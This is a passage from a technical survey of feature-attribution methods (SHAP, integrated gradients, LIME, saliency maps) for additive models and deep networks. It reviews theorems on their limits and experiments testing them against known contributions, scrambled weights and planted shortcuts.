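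Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, tested the SHAP result on a real model. They trained a GAM on travel data with the InterpretML software, ran the standard SHAP approximation on it and plotted the scores for one feature. The scores fell almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

The result holds only on the scale on which the model adds up the features' contributions, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the log-odds scale. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on the other features. SHAP scores calculated from a GAM's probabilities will therefore not match its graphs.

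### What happens with a product

The simplest model with an interaction is f = x₁ × x₂. Suppose the input is (2, 3) and the reference is (0, 0), so the output is 6 and the reference output is 0.

For SHAP, the first feature to become known contributes nothing because the other is still zero, and the second contributes all 6, so each feature averages 3 over the two orders. For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α at a fraction α of the way along the path. The score for x₁ is therefore 2 × ∫ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the score for x₂ is 3 × ∫ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3. Deletion, which resets one feature to its reference value and records the drop, gives 6 for each. The plain gradient at (2, 3) is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

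| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3 | 3 | How should the 6 be divided, averaging over the order in which features become known? |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | How should the 6 be divided if both features grow together from the reference? |
| Deletion | 6 | 6 | How much does the output drop if only this feature is reset? |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast does the output change as this feature increases slightly? |

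All of these numbers are correct. The gradient, unlike SHAP, shows that raising the output takes a smaller change in x₁ than in the other feature. The deletion scores add up to 12, twice the output, because deleting either feature removes the whole joint effect.

In an additive model, attributions don't depend on the order in which features are added or the path along which gradients are integrated. If all three methods use the same reference, resetting a feature lowers the output by exactly the amount that SHAP and integrated gradients attribute to it. This amount is the change in the feature's own term, and the gradient is that term's slope. When features interact, resetting attributes the full joint effect to every feature involved, while SHAP divides it among them, so the two can agree at every input only if the model has no interactions.

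The choice of reference also matters more than it does in an additive model. With (1, 1) as the reference instead of (0, 0), SHAP and integrated gradients both give the product's two features scores of 2 and 3, so the features are no longer tied. In an additive model, changing the reference shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every input, so the difference between two people's scores for that feature stays the same.

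### Counting the interactions

Bordt and von Luxburg extend this from one product to any model. They define a GAM of order n as a sum of terms that each involve at most n features:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over all sets S of at most n features

An ordinary GAM has order 1, and an EBM with pairwise terms has order 2. If n equals the total number of features d, any function qualifies, including a deep network. There are many ways to split a function into such terms, but each rule for removing features fixes one split. Given that split, the Shapley value of feature i is

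φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) f₁₂…d

Each interaction is shared equally among the features in it. In the product example, the joint term is 6 and all others are zero, so each feature gets 3. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether an interaction was involved. The additive model 1.5x₁ + x₂ also gives 3 and 3 at the same input, though resetting one feature lowers its output by 3, compared with 6 in the product model. A feature can even score zero because its interactions cancel out.

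Their remedy is a family of explanations, n-Shapley values, that assign a score to every group of up to n features. They proved that these scores exactly recover the terms of any GAM of order n. In principle, a deep network therefore has an exact explanation of the same kind as a GAM's, but it may need very many terms. With d features, there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 triples, and 2ᵈ − 1 nonempty groups of all sizes.

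| Data | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 10 columns | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| The pneumonia data, 46 columns | 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 |
| Image of 100 by 100 pixels | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion |

The pneumonia GAM kept only 10 of its 1,035 possible pairs, which is why people could read it.

A model need not use every possible interaction, and Bordt and von Luxburg measured how many were present in several kinds of model, using tabular datasets with few enough features to evaluate every subset. A random forest that predicted income used interactions among many features at once. So did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which tended to be less accurate than a GAM with no interactions, so complicated interactions don't always mean that a model has found something useful. On the more complex datasets, though, some model with interactions was usually slightly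 more accurate than the GAM. Complicated interactions can also be hard to measure. With up to a million samples, the researchers could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. They did not test a deep network for images, so the experiment doesn't show how many orders of interaction such a network needs.

### What a score leaves undetermined

People often use an attribution to find out what the model would do with a slightly different input. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist may want to know whether the diagnosis depends on a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general answer such questions.

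They set the problem up as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature near the input x or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true, both taken for the worst-case model. Someone who flips a coin has 0.5 for each. Someone who always picks the second has 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem is that no rule based on the attribution can do better:

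specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which means the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the reference data. The other is linearity, which means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. The feature must also be able to vary continuously around x, and the reference data must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in either way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

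The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the reference data. Whether f rises or falls near x, one can adjust it farther away until the average gives any chosen score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive the same score, so one can't tell from the score alone which model produced it.

The models in this proof are additive, so interactions don't cause the failure. The user is asking about the slope of a curve, but a score gives its height relative to some average. Even a GAM's age score of +5 doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling at that age. People who have the GAM can see the slope because its graph shows the whole curve, but a user who received only its SHAP scores could not.

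"No better than guessing" describes what can be guaranteed, not how often attributions for a particular trained network are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, they proved that the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 in between 25 and 50 per cent of cases. They also trained networks on five tables and three image datasets and checked the attributions against how the networks responded to changed inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image test changed one pixel at a time, and people who use heat maps usually care about regions.

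Other methods can reliably answer some of these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can correctly show whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs and check how its output changes. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark and the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves the output by over 1 per cent, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

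Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use a weaker standard, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data points that the prediction alone left possible. SHAP fails even this standard if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. It also fails for GAMs whose curves are such trees. SHAP reports each curve's contribution exactly, but a sufficiently jagged curve can have that value at one point and any values elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. Gradients become informative when there is a known limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. Collecting a finite number of further explanations does not make the uninformative cases informative.

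Besides the explanation, the user therefore needs to know that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data. They still consider such explanations useful as a rough guide for debugging. The LIME explanation that exposed the newsgroup classifier's use of message headers was useful in this way, because it gave people a suspicion they could check.

### Local approximations and the choice of neighbourhood

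In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) trace disagreements between explanation methods to the altered inputs each one uses. They show that eight methods, including LIME, the standard SHAP approximation, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the network. LIME and SHAP use copies of the input with some features switched off, plain gradients use copies with tiny random shifts, and integrated gradients use copies scaled down towards zero. The methods also differ in how they measure the error of the fit. Grad-CAM does not belong to this family.

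The product x₁ × x₂ shows how much the choice matters. Near (2, 3), the gradient gives the approximation 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3). This equals the true output, 6.3, at (2.1, 3), but at (0, 0) it equals −6 when the true output is 0. The SHAP approximation instead starts from 0 and adds a score of 3 for each feature present. It is correct when both features are present or both are absent, but gives 3 instead of 0 when only one is present.

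Han and colleagues generalize this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the largest error that the best linear model makes on any of the network's inputs. Any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least D in some other neighbourhood. If the network is linear, D is zero and one explanation can be accurate everywhere. For any other network, "the best explanation" has no meaning unless we specify which changes to the input are of interest.

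This also affects how researchers test explanations, and the choice of test partly determines which method does best. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features each method ranked as least important. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers replaced those features with zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when they added random noise.

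Bordt and von Luxburg deny that SHAP is a local approximation, because its scores depend on the input's own values and not on how the model behaves nearby. Their disagreement with Han and colleagues is largely about the word "local", since the altered inputs in Han and colleagues' account may have most of their features removed and so be very far from the original. On either account, SHAP scores do not describe what small changes to the input would do.

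### Correlated features and impossible inputs

The derivation for additive models relied on SHAP drawing the missing features without regard to the known ones. Another version, conditional SHAP, draws only values that are plausible given the known features. Suppose two columns contain the same information, like the education columns in the income data, so that x₂ always equals x₁, and both average zero. The model f = x₁ ignores x₂, but conditional SHAP still gives each column x₁/2, because knowing x₂ is enough to know what the model will predict. Bordt and von Luxburg show that conditional SHAP is guaranteed to recover a GAM only if the features are independent.

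Interventional SHAP correctly gives x₂ a score of zero, but it does so by running the model on inputs whose two education columns contradict each other, which never happens for a real person. A model can behave very strangely on such inputs without affecting any real prediction. For example, f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ makes exactly the same predictions as f = x₁ for every real person, but its interventional SHAP scores are 101x₁ and −100x₁. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that, for two perfectly correlated features and models that are constant on each cell of a grid, interventional SHAP carries no information about predictions on real data.

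Both models in the example are additive, so GAMs have this problem too. Their graphs would be exact but would still suggest opposite conclusions about the second column. An EBM trains on each feature in turn, which tends to share an effect between overlapping columns, but the result is only one of many models that predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite ways, a faithful ranking must change when one model replaces the other. A ranking can stay the same only if it misdescribes one of the models or leaves the pair unranked.

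Images make the problem worse because neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values. A photograph with grey patches is an unrealistic input, like a record in which a person's education columns contradict each other.

### The cost of an exact explanation

Calculating exact SHAP values from the definition means going through all 2ᵈ subsets of d features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit at around 20 features, or about a million subsets. The additive derivation avoids going through the subsets because it needs only one average per curve.

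Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out when such shortcuts exist. They call a calculation efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The table gives their results for inputs that take a few fixed values, alongside earlier results for non-additive models. A neural additive model is a GAM whose curves are small neural networks. Entries marked "hard" have no efficient method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

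| Task | EBMs and neural additive models | Neural networks and tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features that guarantee the decision | Efficient | Hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change could alter the decision | Efficient | Hard |
| Calculate exact SHAP scores for a predicted amount | Efficient | Hard |
| Calculate exact SHAP scores for a yes-or-no decision | Hard, but efficient at limited numerical precision | Hard, even at limited precision |
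| Decide whether a feature can ever affect the decision | Hard | Hard |

The yes-or-no case is hard because turning the sum into a decision destroys additivity, the same problem that arose earlier with probabilities. In practice, people usually avoid this by calculating SHAP scores from the sum itself. The last row is more surprising because it means a model can be easy to plot even when a simple question about it has no efficient answer.

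The advantage shrinks when features are continuous. Exact SHAP scores for a predicted amount become hard to compute for EBMs and neural additive models too, because a single curve may be a large ensemble or network whose average is hard to compute. The scores can still be computed efficiently for GAMs with smooth spline curves. Bassan and colleagues point out that sorting values into bins, as EBM software already does, makes the scores easy to compute again.

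Recent work on networks has mostly confirmed that exact SHAP values are hard to compute and looked for exceptions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the hardness results to several versions of SHAP, including the one with a single reference input. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that the calculation is efficient for binarized networks if both width and sparsity are fixed, but that limiting depth alone does not help. *Verified SHAP* (2026) develops provable upper and lower bounds on the exact value, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) offers a better approximation of it.

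These hardness results concern the worst case, so an approximation may be good enough for a given network. But faster computation would not remove the earlier problems, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem and the results of Günther and colleagues apply to exact scores.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not justify conclusions about how the phenomenon itself works. Scientists who train a network on brain scans or climate records usually want to learn about brains or the climate, and they may treat such an explanation as evidence of how these work. But reliability tests only compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests only compare the explanation with the model.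 Neither examines whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

The first of the argument's three cases is a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks were using markers at the edge of the image as well as the lungs. The markers indicated where an image came from, and sick and healthy patients came from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance, which exposed the fault.

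In the second case, a clue predicts the disease in every available patient. If sick patients always lay differently on the table, for example, a model could use their posture instead of signs of disease. It would make the same predictions for these patients as a model that used the disease itself, so testing on them could not distinguish the two models. Researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would have to know enough about the disease to arrange or simulate such a case.

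In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no misleading clue. Two such models can still compute the same outputs by different internal steps, with only one model's steps matching the real mechanism. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the matching model believes something true about the mechanism, but only by luck.

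One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model so that it can represent only plausible mechanisms. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but the knowledge then comes from the model's designer, and the explanation only repeats it. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that these hypotheses need support from theory, experiments or other outside evidence.

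Oh and Jin discuss only opaque models, but their argument also applies to GAMs, because it holds even if an explanation is perfectly faithful, and faithfulness is the main thing a glass-box model adds. The asthma term is an example of their second case. As long as every hospital gives asthmatic patients the same special care, a model that predicts a lower risk for them will pass every test on hospital records, and its graph will show exactly what the model computes, even though asthma protects nobody. The designer of an additive model also imposes a structure on it. If two drugs are dangerous only in combination, a GAM without pairwise terms will still show a separate curve for each drug.

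Strange results are quicker to investigate in a glass-box model. When a doctor finds a strange curve in a GAM, the curve is certainly part of the model, and the remaining question is why the data produced it. When a strange region lights up on a deep network's heat map, the explanation method might also be the cause.

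## Explainers tested on additive models whose true contributions are known

The proof that SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model applies only to exact scores. SHAP software usually approximates these scores, and LIME has no comparable proof, so researchers have also tested both methods by experiment. Additive models suit these tests because the true contribution of each term is known. Researchers run the explanation method as if the model were a black box, then compare its scores with the true contributions.

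Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, argue that testing explainers on additive models with known contributions is stricter than the usual tests. One common test checks whether an explanation highlights the parts of an input that people marked relevant, but that rewards explanations that look sensible, whatever the model did. Another uses artificial data in which only certain features should matter, but the trained model may not rely on those features.

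### Making the scores comparable

The methods report their scores in different units. Suppose a model contains the term 3x, where x has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a case with x = 2, the term contributes 6. SHAP gives 4.5, because it measures from the term's average of 1.5. LIME standardizes the data and then reports a slope, which here is 1.5. Some earlier tests took the coefficient, 3, as the right answer for every method. Carmichael and Scheirer instead add the term's average back to the SHAP score, and they convert LIME's slope to the original units and multiply it by x, so both methods give 6.

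Interactions need a further step because SHAP and LIME score single features, while the model may have terms that use several. The researchers' matching procedure, MatchEffects, links a model term to an explainer's score whenever the two share a feature. It then groups all terms and scores that are connected, directly or through other links, and compares each group's total in the model with its total in the explanation. Suppose a model has one term for x₁ that contributes 4 and one joint term for x₂ and x₃ that contributes 6. An explanation that gives the three features 4, 5 and 1 passes because 5 + 1 = 6, whether or not 5 and 1 is a sensible way to divide the 6.

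This makes the test lenient towards SHAP. SHAP divides each interaction into shares, and the matching adds them back together, so exact SHAP scores would pass whatever interactions the model had. Any errors SHAP makes here should come from the software's approximation. The matching is also useless for most deep networks. If a network combines all its inputs, they form a single group, and an explainer can pass by getting only the total right. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) acknowledge this in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the work, and add a second score for how closely the matched terms overlap.

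Their main measure of error is the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explained ones. It is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If the true contributions are 4 and 3, an explanation of 3 and 4 has a distance of 0.04, and one of 4 and −3 has a distance of 0.72. The measure ignores errors in overall size, so an explanation of 8 and 6 has a distance of 0.

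### Two thousand random formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer first generated 2,000 random formulas to use as models, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. They varied the number of features from 2 to 1,024, left some features unused, and let interactions involve two or three features. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction, but SHAP stayed closest to the true contributions.

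The researchers blame assumptions built into the methods, including that features are independent, but that one cannot be the reason in this part of the study because they drew every feature independently. For SHAP, a likelier reason is that the software can try only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets when there are hundreds of features.

LIME explained only 39 per cent of the formulas, compared with 91 per cent for SHAP. It typically failed because it changed the inputs to values for which the formula was undefined, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. Carmichael and Scheirer count this against LIME, but the problem should not carry over to neural networks, which return an output for any numbers they receive. These failures also distort the averages. LIME appeared to improve with more features only because the harder formulas, which it failed to explain, were missing from its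 average.

### Results on real data

The researchers then trained GAMs and neural networks on three public tabular datasets, and a small image network on handwritten digits. The table below gives the average cosine distance for three of the five methods they tested. The third, partial dependence, sets a feature to one value for every example in the data and averages the model's predictions.

| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
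|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Reoffending, GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| Home equity credit, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| Home equity credit, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, image network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

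SHAP was the most accurate method throughout, often by a factor of a hundred or more. The Boston data has a notorious column based on the share of Black residents in each town. For the neural network, LIME's scores for this column were off by about three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, and SHAP's by about 0.13 times. Someone using LIME to check the model for racial bias could easily have missed how the column affected the model's predicted prices.

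Not all of these errors mean that the explainer got the model wrong, however. In an additive model, partial dependence gives the correct curve for each feature plus a constant, the average of everything else in the model. Carmichael and Scheirer describe no correction for that constant, and they note that some of the explained curves had the right shape but were too high or too low. LIME has a similar problem with curved terms, because it describes how the model behaves near the input, while the test scores it on how much each feature contributed. For example, the term x² contributes 9 at x = 3, and the line that best fits the curve near that point is 6x − 9. A slope of 6 is correct, but the test multiplies it by 3 and gets 18, because the −9 has gone into a constant that all the features share.

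Conditional SHAP had an error of 0.111 on the Boston GAM, which surprised the researchers because ordinary SHAP had an error of 0.001. But conditional SHAP can credit columns that the model ignores, so it would differ from the model's own terms even if the software estimated it perfectly.

### Whether failure carries over to deep networks

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that we should not expect a method that does badly on additive models to do well on black boxes, since ordinary networks have more and larger interactions. The random formulas support this more clearly than the real data does. LIME and partial dependence did worse on the GAM than on the neural network for all three tables, and LIME's error on the Boston GAM was almost four times its error on the network. Both models used the same randomly chosen combinations of features, so the number of interactions cannot explain the difference.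 Perhaps the GAMs' curves bent more, which would hurt a method that fits straight lines, but the study did not test this.

These networks were also atypical, because each was a sum of small networks, one for each term, and so was as additive as the GAM. The image network was given only the digits 0, 1, 5 and 8, shrunk to 12 by 10 pixels. Its one convolutional layer processed separate pairs of pixels, giving 60 two-pixel terms, whereas a normal image network combines evidence from the whole picture. Even on this very simple network, SHAP's error was at least 16 times as large as on any of the tables, and its worst explanation gave some contributions the wrong sign.

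A failure on an additive model refutes the claim that a method is faithful to every model, but it doesn't show how the method will perform on a particular deep network. Success is even less informative, because SHAP's near-zero errors on the tabular data depend on additivity, which deep networks lack. In the 2021 version, Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can expose a poor method but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models.

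*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests explainers on ordinary black boxes, whose true contributions are unknown. It turns each explanation into one curve per feature, adds the curves as in a GAM, and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. The test covered 13 tabular datasets and four kinds of model: boosted trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540.

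SHAP therefore stays first and LIME last when the models have interactions, at least on tables. But LIME trails partly because its curves are the wrong size. When the researchers let a regression stretch or shrink each curve, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose less, to 0.823. LIME's fitting procedure pulls its slopes towards zero, so its curves had much of the right information at the wrong scale. SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On artificial tables with independent features, it did very slightly worse than partial dependence, which is provably the best additive summary when features are independent.

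Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, suggest training a GAM on the same data as the black box to tell whether good results on additive models should carry over. If the GAM is as accurate as the black box, or can imitate its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that black box. If not, the black box probably relies on interactions that SHAP blurs together. They report that GAMs often pass this test on tabular data but fall far short when classifying birds in photographs. Imitating predictions is a better check than matching accuracy, because equally accurate models can compute different things.

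### A heart-disease model with 442,067 respondents

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a similar test on a much larger table, the answers of 442,067 people to a 2022 US health survey. They trained an EBM to identify respondents who had ever had a heart attack, and it was about as accurate as the nine other models they tried. They then tested whether post-hoc methods would rank the features' importance in the same order as the EBM.

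The researchers compared feature rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP, the approximation of SHAP that works on any model, reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, which means about 86 and 94 per cent of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. LIME stayed near 0.63 however many samples it had. The overlap between LIME's ten most important features and the EBM's was 0.45, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. LIME therefore got about four of the top ten wrong, although the researchers interpret the score as roughly half wrong.

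KernelSHAP's improvement from 0.724 to 0.870 must come from lower estimation error, since the model and the definition of importance stayed the same. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because the EBM had pairwise terms, including ones that combined sex with age, general health and smoking. Suppose that the curve for age contributes 5 on average, the curve for sex contributes 4, and a joint term for sex and smoking contributes another 4 in the same direction. Ranking by the curves alone puts age first, while SHAP gives half of the joint term to sex, which raises sex to 6 and puts it first, and neither ranking is wrong. The study does not describe how it assigned pairwise terms to single features, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap this explains.

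The split between curves and pairwise terms is itself partly a convention. For example, x₁x₂ is the same function as

x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) − 1

The first version has no single-feature terms and the second has two. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warn that interaction terms can absorb single-feature effects in this way unless the model has a rule against it, such as requiring every term to average zero along each of its features. They also list several ways to measure a feature's importance once its curve is settled, and these can rank features differently. Suppose one feature adds 1 for half the population and subtracts 1 for the rest, while another adds 4.5 for one person in ten and subtracts 0.5 for everybody else. The first feature is more important by average absolute contribution (1 against 0.9), but the second is more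 important by variance (2.25 against 1).

LIME's shortfall cannot be due to too few samples, because more samples did not help. Some of it may come from a difference in definition, since a feature with a U-shaped curve can contribute a lot and still have a slope near zero. The set-up may also have hurt LIME, because the researchers gave it categories coded as whole numbers, and a straight line through arbitrary codes for, say, the 50 states means very little. Carmichael and Scheirer designed their conversions and matching to remove differences of this kind, which a comparison of rankings does not do.

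### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

A GAM's known contributions are a limited answer key, because another GAM with similar accuracy can have different ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The four best kinds had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could contradict each other. On the reoffending data, a GAM built from smooth splines showed a strong effect of race. A variant of the EBM that picks the most useful feature at each step showed almost none, and was slightly more accurate. This variant could still be biased, because a model that uses few features can pick up a racial pattern through other columns correlated with race.

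In a dataset of intensive-care patients, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Most of the patients with missing values were healthier, so the EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332. The spline model smoothed out the drop, so a data scientist using that model would not have seen the problem in its curve. Kaur and colleagues planted the same fault at age 38.

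Chang and colleagues also replaced the outcomes in real tables with ones generated by a GAM whose curves they knew. Each algorithm tended to recover the curves best when the data came from the same kind of algorithm. Tree-based GAMs produced abrupt jumps in the blood pressure curve even where the true curve was smooth.

Correlated features make such disagreements more likely. Zhang and colleagues generated data from a known formula and trained GAMs with neural-network curves on two sets of three features. The typical error was 0.528 with the features the formula used directly and 0.539 when a correlated feature replaced one of them. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) reduces the ambiguity by penalizing curves that rise and fall together, with little loss of accuracy.

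None of this invalidates a test that checks explanations of a GAM against that GAM's own curves, because the curves still correctly describe what the GAM computes. It matters when the reference contributions come from a different model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also compared the EBM's ranking with SHAP scores for XGBoost, a large ensemble of boosted trees, and τ levelled off at 0.884, slightly higher than KernelSHAP's agreement on the EBM itself. The shortfall from 1 could be due to SHAP, the definition of importance, or XGBoost having learned something different, and τ alone cannot distinguish these causes.

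## Explainers tested on image and language networks

Networks that classify photographs or continue a text don't come with known correct explanations, as additive models do, so researchers use partial substitutes. They can erase what a network learned and check whether its explanations change. They can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know one thing the network relies on, or build a network that runs a known algorithm.

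### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if an explanation describes what a network learned, it must change when that learning is removed. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. At each stage they compared the saliency maps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

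"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the networks' weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive maps. These maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. Anyone using Guided Backprop or Guided Grad-CAM to debug a network would have seen nearly the same picture whatever the network had learned.

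After the weights in several layers were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores had changed little. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A linear model shows why. If the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and the reference is a black image, integrated gradients gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit survives. The plain gradient is just the weights, so for a random linear model it looks like static.

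The maps that changed least also resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance to the structure of image networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In a photo of a bird against a smooth sky, the pattern of active units is the same across the sky, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at the edge of a wing. A map can therefore outline the bird even if the network is untrained, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the map convincing.

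A method that fails the test cannot explain what the network learned in training, but a method can pass without explaining anything. A program that converted the weights into meaningless static would pass, because different weights would produce different static. Unlike the tests on additive models, this one compares explanations only with each other, not with what the network computed.

Two studies qualified the original result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. That fits the original finding, because Guided Backprop modifies them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised the more serious objection that the outcome depends on the images and the task as well as the method. It used pictures of two objects, such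 as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This modified test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

The disagreement is probably about what tests on ordinary photographs can show. If a picture has one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are not necessarily wrong. But the 2021 result does not establish that Guided Backprop is reliable in everyday use, because few real tasks include a second object for checking whether the map would move.

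### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added three kinds of shortcut to training images: a text tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each was attached to a single class. In a set of hand X-rays labelled by bone age, for example, they put the tag on every image of a child before puberty. The other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

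A network might not use a shortcut in its data, so the researchers checked whether each network did. They added the tag to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the tag's class. They treated the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every class and every shortcut.

They then measured how visually similar each saliency map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They regarded scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for images with a tag, first for a network that relied on the tag and then for one that ignored it.

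| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, though a little less strongly when it did not. On the dog photographs the difference almost vanished, and for plain gradients it reversed. A bright tag in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on the tag. The tag may stand out, like the bird's wing, because it has sharp edges.

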